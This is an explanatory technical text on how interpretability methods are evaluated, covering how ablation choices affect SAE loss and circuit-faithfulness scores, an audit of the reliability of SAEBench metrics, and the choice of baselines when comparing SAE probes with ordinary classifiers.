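The ablation replaces the whole activation with something uninformative, to show how bad the loss could get. Zero ablation uses zeros and mean ablation uses the average activation. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 and rises to 2.5 with the SAE. If zero ablation gives a loss of 12, the SAE recovers 9.5/10 = 95%. If mean ablation gives 7, the same SAE recovers 4.5/5 = 90%, so the reported shortfall doubles from 5% to 10%.

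The percentage of loss an SAE recovers depends on how much the loss rises when that part of the model is ablated. This doesn't affect the ranking of SAEs tested at the same place in the model with the same ablation, but it makes comparisons between places less reliable. Suppose ablating one part of a model raises the loss from 2.0 to 12.0, and an SAE there raises it to 2.5. That SAE recovers 95%. If ablating another part raises the loss from 2.0 to only 2.1, an SAE there that raises it to 2.05 recovers 50%, although it does a tenth of the damage.

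Some researchers therefore propose to report lost performance as equivalent training compute, meaning the compute needed to train a model that performs as well as the original does with the SAE inserted. Suppose that loss can never fall below 1.5, and that cutting training compute a hundredfold doubles the gap between a model's loss and that minimum. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 doubles the gap from 0.5 to 1.0, so the SAE that recovered 95% of the loss has reduced the model to the level of one trained with 1% of the compute. In a weaker model, a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 would be equivalent to keeping about 36% of the compute.

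An early estimate for the best published SAE was about 10% by this measure, with a guess of between 1% and 10% for most others. The best one, described in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4.

Converting the increase in loss to an equivalent reduction in training compute shows more clearly than loss recovered how much the SAE degrades the model. However, the conversion requires a reliable curve relating loss to compute, which takes a lot of compute to obtain, and it doesn't show whether the SAE is useful for a particular task. Publishing the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss under ablation takes no extra work and lets readers calculate whichever metric they want.

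### Faithfulness of circuits

Researchers similarly test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. The most studied case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

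A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Researchers can measure the probability of the right answer, "Mary", or the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference because probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

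One form of activation patching runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores one component's original activation. Suppose the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of −4 between "Mary" and the only other possible name, so "Mary" has a probability of 1.8%. Restoring a helpful component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises that probability to 11.9%, while restoring a harmful one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.2%. The two effects are equally large in logits, but in probability the harmful one is only about one-sixth as large and is easy to overlook.

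The method of corrupting the prompt also mattered. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to the key words with swapping them for similar words. The two methods picked out different heads in the IOI circuit. When the researchers added noise and used probability as the metric, one head that normally helps appeared to hurt performance. The noise may have put the model in a state it never reaches on real text.

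Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a single circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated whole heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Taking the replacements from another prompt instead, which is called resampling, lowered the score, while ablating edges, the connections between components, raised it. Ablating a head affects every component that receives its output, whereas ablating an edge affects only one. Ablating edges at specific tokens best matched the original hypothesis and gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right answer was larger than the whole model's.

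The order of averaging also changed the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2.5/2.75 = 91%, but the average of the ratios is (80% + 200%)/2 = 140%.

Miller and colleagues describe a case in which sound methods appeared to fail because the answer key was based on a different ablation from the one the methods used. They studied a tiny model, compiled from a known program, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the edge count as part of the circuit. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves the information intact and the edge counts as unnecessary. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used resampling, but the answer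 key was based on zero ablation, and the algorithms did not fully match it. With a key based on resampling, and with two of the algorithms adapted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Miller and colleagues concluded that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model selects between the names.

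### What the benchmark settled

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark fixed many of these choices so that methods could compete on equal terms. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used the logit difference, while conceding that no choice was perfect, and specified a replacement prompt for every test prompt. They defined faithfulness as

f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything ablated).

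They also separated two aims that earlier papers had mixed, and gave each its own metric. CPR is the average of f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. It suits finding components that help the model do the task. CMD is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better. It suits finding everything that affects the behaviour, including components that harm performance. If one method's circuits always have f = 1.5 and another's always have f = 0.9, the first method scores better on CPR (1.5 against 0.9) and the second scores better on CMD (0.1 against 0.5).

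This happened in a public competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported that a method combining several algorithms had the strongest CPR scores, while a method that filtered out edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that a method that correctly finds strong harmful components gets a worse CMD, because including them in its circuits lowers f.

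Using one fixed test for all methods also favours those that resemble the test. Mueller and colleagues ran one algorithm, edge attribution patching, with different ablations, and scored the resulting circuits with replacement prompts. They also tested the algorithm on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly how well each method ranked the true edges above the others.

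| Method | CMD on IOI in GPT-2 (lower is better) | Ranking of edges in the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, replacement prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Replacement prompts scored far better than mean ablation on CMD, as Mueller and colleagues expected, but slightly worse on the known circuit. Exact patching was best on CMD but worse than random on the known circuit. The table shows that a good CMD score does not guarantee that a method has found the right edges. It does not show that CMD is wrong, because the two measures were applied to different models and exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow. Methods that selected whole components did poorly on CMD, probably because the benchmark counts every outgoing edge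 of a component towards the circuit's size.

A circuit can also score higher on faithfulness under one ablation method than another, yet reproduce fewer of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, late 2026) retested the original IOI circuit. With mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. With resampling, its faithfulness was 0.644 and it reproduced 40.6% of the errors.

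An average over all prompts hides a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because errors are rare. GPT-2 made 225 errors on one set of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that always answered correctly would have agreed with it 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors. Zhang and colleagues added heads that the circuit had omitted, at particular tokens, and raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

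Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two circuits of equal size also better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts. They made alternative circuits by swapping edges or heads in and out of known ones. On a task where the model must complete a year later than a given one, the more faithful circuit reproduced the answers less well in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation cases, it was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. However, zero ablation was more reliable than mean ablation when they compared the published IOI circuit with alternatives, with an error rate of 3.9% rather than 33.9%.

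Geng and colleagues used resampling to judge the answers on new prompts, which probably made resampling look better than the other ablations. But errors also occurred when both scores used resampling. When circuits found by four automated methods were compared in pairs, the more faithful circuit was worse in 13–24% of pairs.

The benchmark has usefully standardised how to compare methods, but no ablation has proved best in general. If a paper reports results for only one ablation, readers cannot tell whether a method scored best because of the circuits it found or because of the ablation used.

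### Questions to ask of a metric

Before relying on a metric, a researcher can ask:

- What useless result would score well? The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit, so faithfulness means little without a measure of size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and also checks whether the model fails when the circuit is removed.
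- What is in the denominator? If ablation barely changes the model's score, dividing by that change can produce almost any number. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) marks faithfulness as invalid in such cases.
- Do a few directions, tokens or prompts determine the result? Recalculating the score without them takes little effort.
- Would another reasonable version reverse the ranking? If so, the researcher should report both, or explain why one fits the claim better.
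- Could two different answers both score well? *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) considers circuits that share few edges but each preserve nearly all of a model's performance. A high score for one of them would not show that it is the only mechanism.
- Does the score improve when the method does? Some metrics for SAEs get worse as training proceeds.

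## Checking whether a benchmark can rank dictionaries

Researchers mostly use SAE benchmarks to choose between dictionaries. This works only if scores vary more between dictionaries than by chance, and if better dictionaries get better scores. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, tested six of its metrics for both properties. Other researchers can use the same procedure on any benchmark of this kind.

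### What SAEBench measures

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs to find out what reconstruction and sparsity miss. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, is trained to reconstruct each activation from its first few latents alone, and again from increasingly large sets, which encourages it to use the early latents for general concepts. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but came first on five of the eight metrics.

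Sparse probing tests whether a human-labelled concept, such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a few latents. Researchers run texts through the SAE and average each latent's activity over each text. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a probe on those latents alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 tasks from five datasets.

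Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether ablating a few latents can remove one concept and leave another intact:

1. Train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only texts about male professors and female nurses. The probe can then rely on gender.
2. Train another probe to detect gender, and find the N latents that contribute most to it.
3. Set these latents to zero, and test the profession probe on texts where both professions include men and women equally.

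The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and an unbiased probe gets 90%, SCR is 15/30 = 0.5. "SCR top-10" means that N is 10.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to any set of classes, such as five professions. Researchers train a probe for each class and ablate the N latents that contribute most to one of the probes. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the others, averaged over the classes. If ablating the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, that class contributes 0.18 to the average.

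SAEBench's auto-interpretability score differs slightly from the correlation that Cunningham and colleagues used. A model reads a latent's description and 14 passages, 4 that activate the latent and 10 random ones, and predicts which passages activate it. The score is the model's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A model that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 71%.

This test rarely reveals whether a latent misses texts that fit its description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this by having a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a latent. Of 1,347 latents with auto-interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their new texts. The quality of the texts probably didn't cause these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable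 from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. The two measures can also rank dictionaries in opposite orders. Larger dictionaries generally had better auto-interpretability scores in SAEBench, but Tian and colleagues found that latents in larger dictionaries missed more of the new texts.

RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact a model gives about something without changing others. For example, they copy the values of selected latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and let the model continue. They train the selection of latents on 7,000 examples. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, such as the language Parisians speak. The disentangle score is the average of the two.

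SAEBench later gained a second version of sparse probing, based on the 113 datasets of the study that Till criticised.

### Rescoring one dictionary

Chanin first scored one pretrained Gemma Scope SAE five times, using a different evaluation seed and recomputing the activations each time so that the runs were independent. The SAE has about 65,000 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b. Because the SAE didn't change between runs, any differences in its scores were noise.

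| Score | Standard deviation (s) | Mean | s as a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, 1 latent | 0.001 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| 113-dataset probing, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.003 | 0.852 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
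| RAVEL disentangle | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.022 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column answers a practical question: if researchers score two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before they can conclude that the SAEs differ? Suppose the SAEs are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, and it would exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ only 5% of the time. But Chanin had to estimate σ from five runs, and an estimate from so few runs can easily be too low. The t-distribution corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.776, its value for five runs (four degrees of freedom). The smallest reliable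 difference is therefore

2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

For SCR top-10, s is 0.008 and the threshold is 0.031. If one SAE scores 0.174 and another 0.200, the difference is only 0.026, so the scores cannot rank them, even though one is 15% higher. Averaging three evaluation seeds for each SAE would lower the threshold to about 2.27 s, or 0.018, and the same difference would then be reliable. (Chanin gives 1.6 s for three seeds, but the audit's own formula gives 2.27 s.)

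A reliable difference in this sense shows that two particular dictionaries differ, but not that one training method is better than another, because retraining with a new seed could change the result.

The percentages in the table can also make a score look more precise than it is. In a reduced version of sparse probing with five latents, a trained SAE scored 0.858 and one with random weights still scored 0.744. Scores for real dictionaries therefore fall within a narrow range, and the threshold of 0.012 is about a tenth of that range. On TPP top-10, the mean was 0.025 and s was 0.010. The resulting threshold of 0.039 is larger than the mean, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

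RAVEL shows how averaging can hide noise. The cause and isolation scores each varied by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average varied by only 0.001. Their errors must nearly cancel, which means that when the copied latents changed the intended fact more often, they also disturbed other facts more often. The low noise of the average is therefore misleading for anyone who cares about only one of these effects.

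Noise also depends on the dictionary. For an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, s for SCR top-500 was 0.060, which makes the threshold 0.236, higher than the SAE's average score of 0.222. Researchers should therefore estimate s on the kind of SAE they want to compare. Estimating s is the cheapest part of the audit. Five runs of the metrics on four SAEs took about 40 hours on one GPU and $30 of language-model calls.

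### Following scores through training

Chanin next checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. More training might not improve every latent, but a score is suspicious if it keeps falling while reconstruction and most other scores improve.

The audit used two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest latent values across a batch of tokens. In each pair, one SAE averaged 50 active latents per token and the other averaged 100. Chanin trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and scored 28 checkpoints of each. The probing, auto-interpretability and RAVEL disentangle scores improved with training, but the SCR top-500 and TPP top-500 scores fell for all four SAEs.

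SCR top-10 also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Chanin measured these slopes from 100 million tokens onward, so the steeper one gives a total fall of about 0.09 over the rest of training, roughly three times the threshold for a single comparison.

These results seem to contradict an earlier paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SCR and TPP and reported that both scores rose during training, on average. However, that study included untrained SAEs, ablated 50 latents and trained for only about 200 million tokens. The first tenth of training produced 85% of the final SCR score. Both findings can be true if the scores rise steeply at first and then fall slowly.

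For this reason, Chanin goes too far in writing that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. In the audit's own control experiment, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, while the trained SAE scored 0.208 and 0.046. SCR, at least, clearly separates a trained dictionary from a useless one, so the problem is ranking dictionaries that have all learned something.

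The decline at top-500 is also weaker evidence against the benchmark than the decline at smaller settings, because Karvonen and colleagues presented their main SAEBench results at top-20 and warned that the patterns broke down at 500. At top-20, TPP rose for three of Chanin's four SAEs, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these four. Chanin therefore trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many sets of early latents had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds. For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR top-10, TPP top-10 and sparse probing with one latent, the best variant was different for each seed, so a researcher who trained every variant once could have found any of three variants to be the best.

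Chance alone would produce this pattern in about 13 of the 34 scores, because three random winners would all be different with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5%. Chanin acknowledges this and relies mainly on another calculation, which splits the variation in each score into differences between variants, between training seeds and between checkpoints. In simulations with no real differences, variants accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven scores exceeded 20%. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were 113-dataset probing with one latent, the same test with five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score.

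The other 27 scores did not necessarily fail. The variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction error across all three training seeds, so they did differ in that respect. But their latents may have been about equally good, in which case a sound benchmark should give them similar scores. To settle this, researchers need dictionaries whose true quality they know.

### Comparing scores with known features

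Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations from 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions. For each activation, their program chooses which features are present, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. The features imitate several properties that real ones probably have:

- A few features are common and most are rare, with frequencies from 40% down to 0.05%.
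- Some features tend to occur together.
- About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature ("golden retriever") can be present only if a general one ("dog") is.

About 34 features are present at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so they cannot learn every feature, which is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

Because the features are known, researchers can measure a dictionary's quality directly. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair each dictionary direction with a different planted direction, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and average the pairs' cosine similarities. F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times, and it falls when a latent misses its feature or fires without it. The SAE for three colours in the introduction would have a perfect MCC but a lower F1.

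For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. In the SCR version, for example, planted features replace profession and gender. Chanin then calculated the rank correlation between each score and MCC. The correlation is +1 if the score ranks the SAEs correctly, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the score reverses the order.

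| Score | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents ablated | 500 latents ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |

Sparse probing did better, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could at least partly represent.

SCR top-10 failed a simple check, although it looks acceptable in the table. Chanin built a perfect dictionary, with the exact directions and activity of the first 4,096 features, and SCR top-10 ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP failed at least one of the audit's two main checks at every setting in the table. At top-10 it rose during training but was unrelated to MCC, while at top-100 and top-500 it tracked MCC but fell during training. TPP top-500 also had a correlation of +0.71 on features too rare for the SAEs to have dedicated latents, so it was probably measuring something other than how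 well the SAEs isolated features.

SCR's negative correlations may arise because the test ablates too many latents. In a clean dictionary, a spurious concept takes up only a few latents. Most of the 500 ablated latents would then represent other things, and removing them could damage the probe. If so, the artificial test may exaggerate the problem, because 500 latents are an eighth of these dictionaries but less than 1% of the Gemma Scope SAE.

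A negative correlation between score and true quality is worse for a good new method than noise is. Suppose a researcher finds a way to train better dictionaries and tests it with SCR top-500. If the score and true quality have a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of −0.64 means that the better of two dictionaries gets the higher score only about 27% of the time. The new method would probably score lower than the one it should replace. Using more evaluation seeds would make this wrong result look more certain, because averaging removes the noise but doesn't correct the reversed ranking.

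Even a very precise metric can rank dictionaries wrongly. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs in Chanin's training experiments more clearly than any other measure. But in SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and poor MCC and F1, while Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, which increases interference, these SAEs reconstructed activations better but matched the features worse, apparently because they had learned to exploit the interference.

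### The metric that held up best

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and found that probing across 113 datasets was the most reliable alternative. In the first training experiment, the differences between SAEs on this metric were 5.4 to 6.6 times as large as its fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was at most 4.2 for ordinary sparse probing and was 14.2 for reconstruction error.

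The audit credits two design choices in the 113-dataset test. The test uses more datasets, so the peculiarities of any one matter less. It also tries several strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps the probe simple) and keeps the one that works best on held-out training data, so the result depends less on an arbitrary setting. SCR lacks this protection, and in the artificial data, changing the batch size used to train its probes from 16 to 64 lowered its correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54. Researchers can use the software package *SAE Probes Benchmark* to run the test on any SAE that the SAELens library can load.

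However, this test's score depends only on when latents fire. Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary so that each latent kept its activity but got another latent's direction, and the score stayed at 0.881. Ordinary sparse probing and auto-interpretability scores also hardly changed, but SCR top-10 fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Steering a model requires correct directions, so evaluating dictionaries for that purpose also requires a test that intervenes on the model. RAVEL's disentangle score is the most promising of those in the audit, although SAEBench's version works only with Gemma models and cannot run on artificial activations.

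Probing accuracy can also reach a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs trained on artificial data detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The artificial tasks differed from the 113 real ones, so the results support sparse probing in general more than this particular set of datasets.

The audit has other limits. The noise measurements covered SAEs for three language models, but both training experiments used only Gemma-2-2b. The experiment with four very different SAEs used one training seed for each. The experiment with Matryoshka variants used three, but training may have stopped before the SAEs finished improving.

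The artificial data may not resemble a real network. They are built on the assumption that every feature is a direction, and nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the data reproduce patterns seen in language models. One is that ordinary probes beat SAE latents, with an average F1 of 0.97 against about 0.88 for the best SAEs. Another is that Matryoshka SAEs outperform other SAEs, but this is weaker support, because the evidence for it in language models came partly from SCR and TPP, and because the hierarchies planted in the artificial data suit the Matryoshka design.

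The correlation between SCR top-10 and MCC changed when Chanin altered the artificial data. It was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features occurred more often. Each correlation was computed from only five trained SAEs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

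## Choosing the baseline

Benchmarks such as SAEBench compare dictionaries with one another. To find out whether any dictionary is worth having, researchers need to compare it with something else. A competitor baseline is another method for the same job, such as a probe that detects angry messages. A null baseline is a version with the learning removed or randomised, such as a dictionary of random directions. Competitors show whether people should use the method for that job, and nulls show how high a score can get without learning. An SAE can do well in one comparison and badly in the other:

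| | Beats the competitor | Loses to the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the null | The SAE is useful here, partly because of what it learned | The SAE learned something, but another tool does this job better |
| Ties with the null | The SAE is useful here, but not because of what it learned | The test gives no evidence of learning or usefulness |

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), the 113-dataset study that Till criticised, used competing methods as its baseline. It tested whether people who train probes would get better results if they could also use SAE probes.

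Each dataset was a yes-or-no task, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The researchers ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activations at its last token. For an SAE probe, they selected 16 or 128 latents by the same rule as SAEBench's sparse probing and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers that used the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUROC.

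They called their design the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train all five competitors, choose the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on test data.
2. Add SAE probes to the candidates and repeat the procedure.
3. Subtract the first test result from the second.

SAE probes can pass this test without being better on average. Suppose they beat the best competitor by 0.10 on one task in ten and lose by 0.05 on the others. If validation data correctly identified when to use them, the average score would rise by 0.01. But adding SAE probes as an option can also lower the test score. If an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.86 on test data, and the best competitor scores 0.90 and 0.88, the SAE probe is chosen for its higher validation score and the test score falls by 0.02.

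With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. This did not surprise the researchers, because an ordinary probe with plenty of data can find a good direction by itself. They expected SAEs to help more in four difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive examples.
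- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Covariate shift:** test texts that differ systematically from the training texts, for example because they are in another language. This covered eight tasks.

SAE probes did not improve average performance in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression under covariate shift. For label noise and covariate shift, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression because validation data would have been a poor guide to the test data. They repeated the experiments for the three conditions other than covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results.

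The design slightly disadvantaged SAEs when data were scarce. Several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the SAE probe, so the procedure sometimes chose it without evidence that it was better. However, SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons that did not use this procedure.

In one failure under covariate shift, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. In an earlier post, Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, had described the same problem with other phrases and attributed it to SAEs being trained mainly on English. These failures are therefore better evidence about those SAEs' training data than about SAEs in general.

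### How the early wins disappeared

The earlier post had reached the opposite conclusion. Across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the competitors in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When 30% of the labels were wrong, they won on more than 40% of datasets, and at higher noise levels they won on more than 60%. Subhash and Josh called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They later added a notice that their results had become substantially more negative.

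A win rate of 27% is not strong evidence for SAEs. If chance decides which of two equally good probes scores higher, each should win about half of the comparisons that aren't ties. Occasional wins are also useful only if people can predict them, and the quiver design tests whether they can.

The paper attributes the reversal to this design, stronger baselines and more datasets. Stronger baselines cannot explain all of it. In the scarce-data experiments, the post had already picked the best of five baselines by *test* score, which gave the baselines an unfair advantage. In the label-noise experiments, the post and the paper both used logistic regression as the baseline, but they used different SAEs, numbers of latents and sets of datasets.

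The choice of baseline did matter when the probes read more than one token. Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. It had treated the baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each activation dimension. Single dimensions usually have no meaning of their own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that such a probe works poorly. When they compared SAE probes that used each latent's highest value with ordinary probes on the last token, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

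They then built a better competitor, which learns two directions, v and q. It reads the concept along v and uses q to decide how much each token counts:

score = Σ aₜ (xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) ÷ Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. Suppose only the middle of three tokens is relevant, so the readings along v are 0, 2 and 0, and the readings along q are 0, 3 and 0. The weights are then 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the score is 1.8. A probe on the last token would read 0. When the baselines included this weighted probe, and both they and the SAE could use one token or many, the SAE's win rate fell to 8.7%. The experiment used 60 datasets, so the drop was only a handful of wins.

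The case studies in interpretability also looked less impressive when repeated with ordinary probes. One used CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text fired on sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. But logistic regression on the original activations pointed to the same kind of labeling mistakes.

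The latent still did much better than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels. That comparison favours any classifier that fits the given labels loosely, since one that copied every label would score 0% on those sentences and one that guessed would score 50%. When the researchers used the majority votes as the labels for all the test sentences, the latent and logistic regression had about the same accuracy.

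### Competitors that use labels

A probe needs labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without any. This difference can make a comparison unfair, but it didn't in the 113-dataset study, because the SAE probes used the same labelled examples to select and weight their latents. The SAEs had also already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. This should have helped most when labels were scarce, so the scarce-data condition was a reasonable place to look for an SAE advantage.

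The comparison changes if only the baseline uses labels. Suppose researchers pick an SAE latent by reading its description and compare it with a probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples. If the probe wins, it is the better detector for anyone who has 1,000 labelled examples, but someone without them cannot use it. Reporting how many examples the probe needs to match the latent would be more informative. The SAE saves an afternoon of labelling at most if the probe needs 20, but it could be valuable if the probe needs 5,000, even though the probe does better with enough examples.

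Better baselines than labelled probes for discovering unknown concepts include clustering, principal component analysis and asking a language model to read the texts and suggest patterns. Prompting is a fair baseline for steering if the goal is only to change a model's behaviour, but less so if the goal is to test what a latent represents.

Researchers should put as much work into the baseline as into their own method. Kantamneni and colleagues cite another study in which SAE probes outperformed the baselines after several modifications. One modification let the SAE probes use many tokens, while the baselines used only one.

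### SAEs with frozen parts

To build null baselines, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. They tried three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay random, but the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, while the decoder and the thresholds for firing are learned.
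- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each dictionary direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The paper's main claim is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's disentangle score. Each score comes from a baseline that did well on that measure. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, but the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is free to learn a great deal.

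To see how much, let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a direction at right angles to it that would help the SAE reconstruct activations. The latent can move to

d = 0.8r + 0.6f.

This vector has length √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 to r, which the rule allows, and 0.6 to f. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the latent can be almost 30 times as closely aligned with f as a random direction would be.

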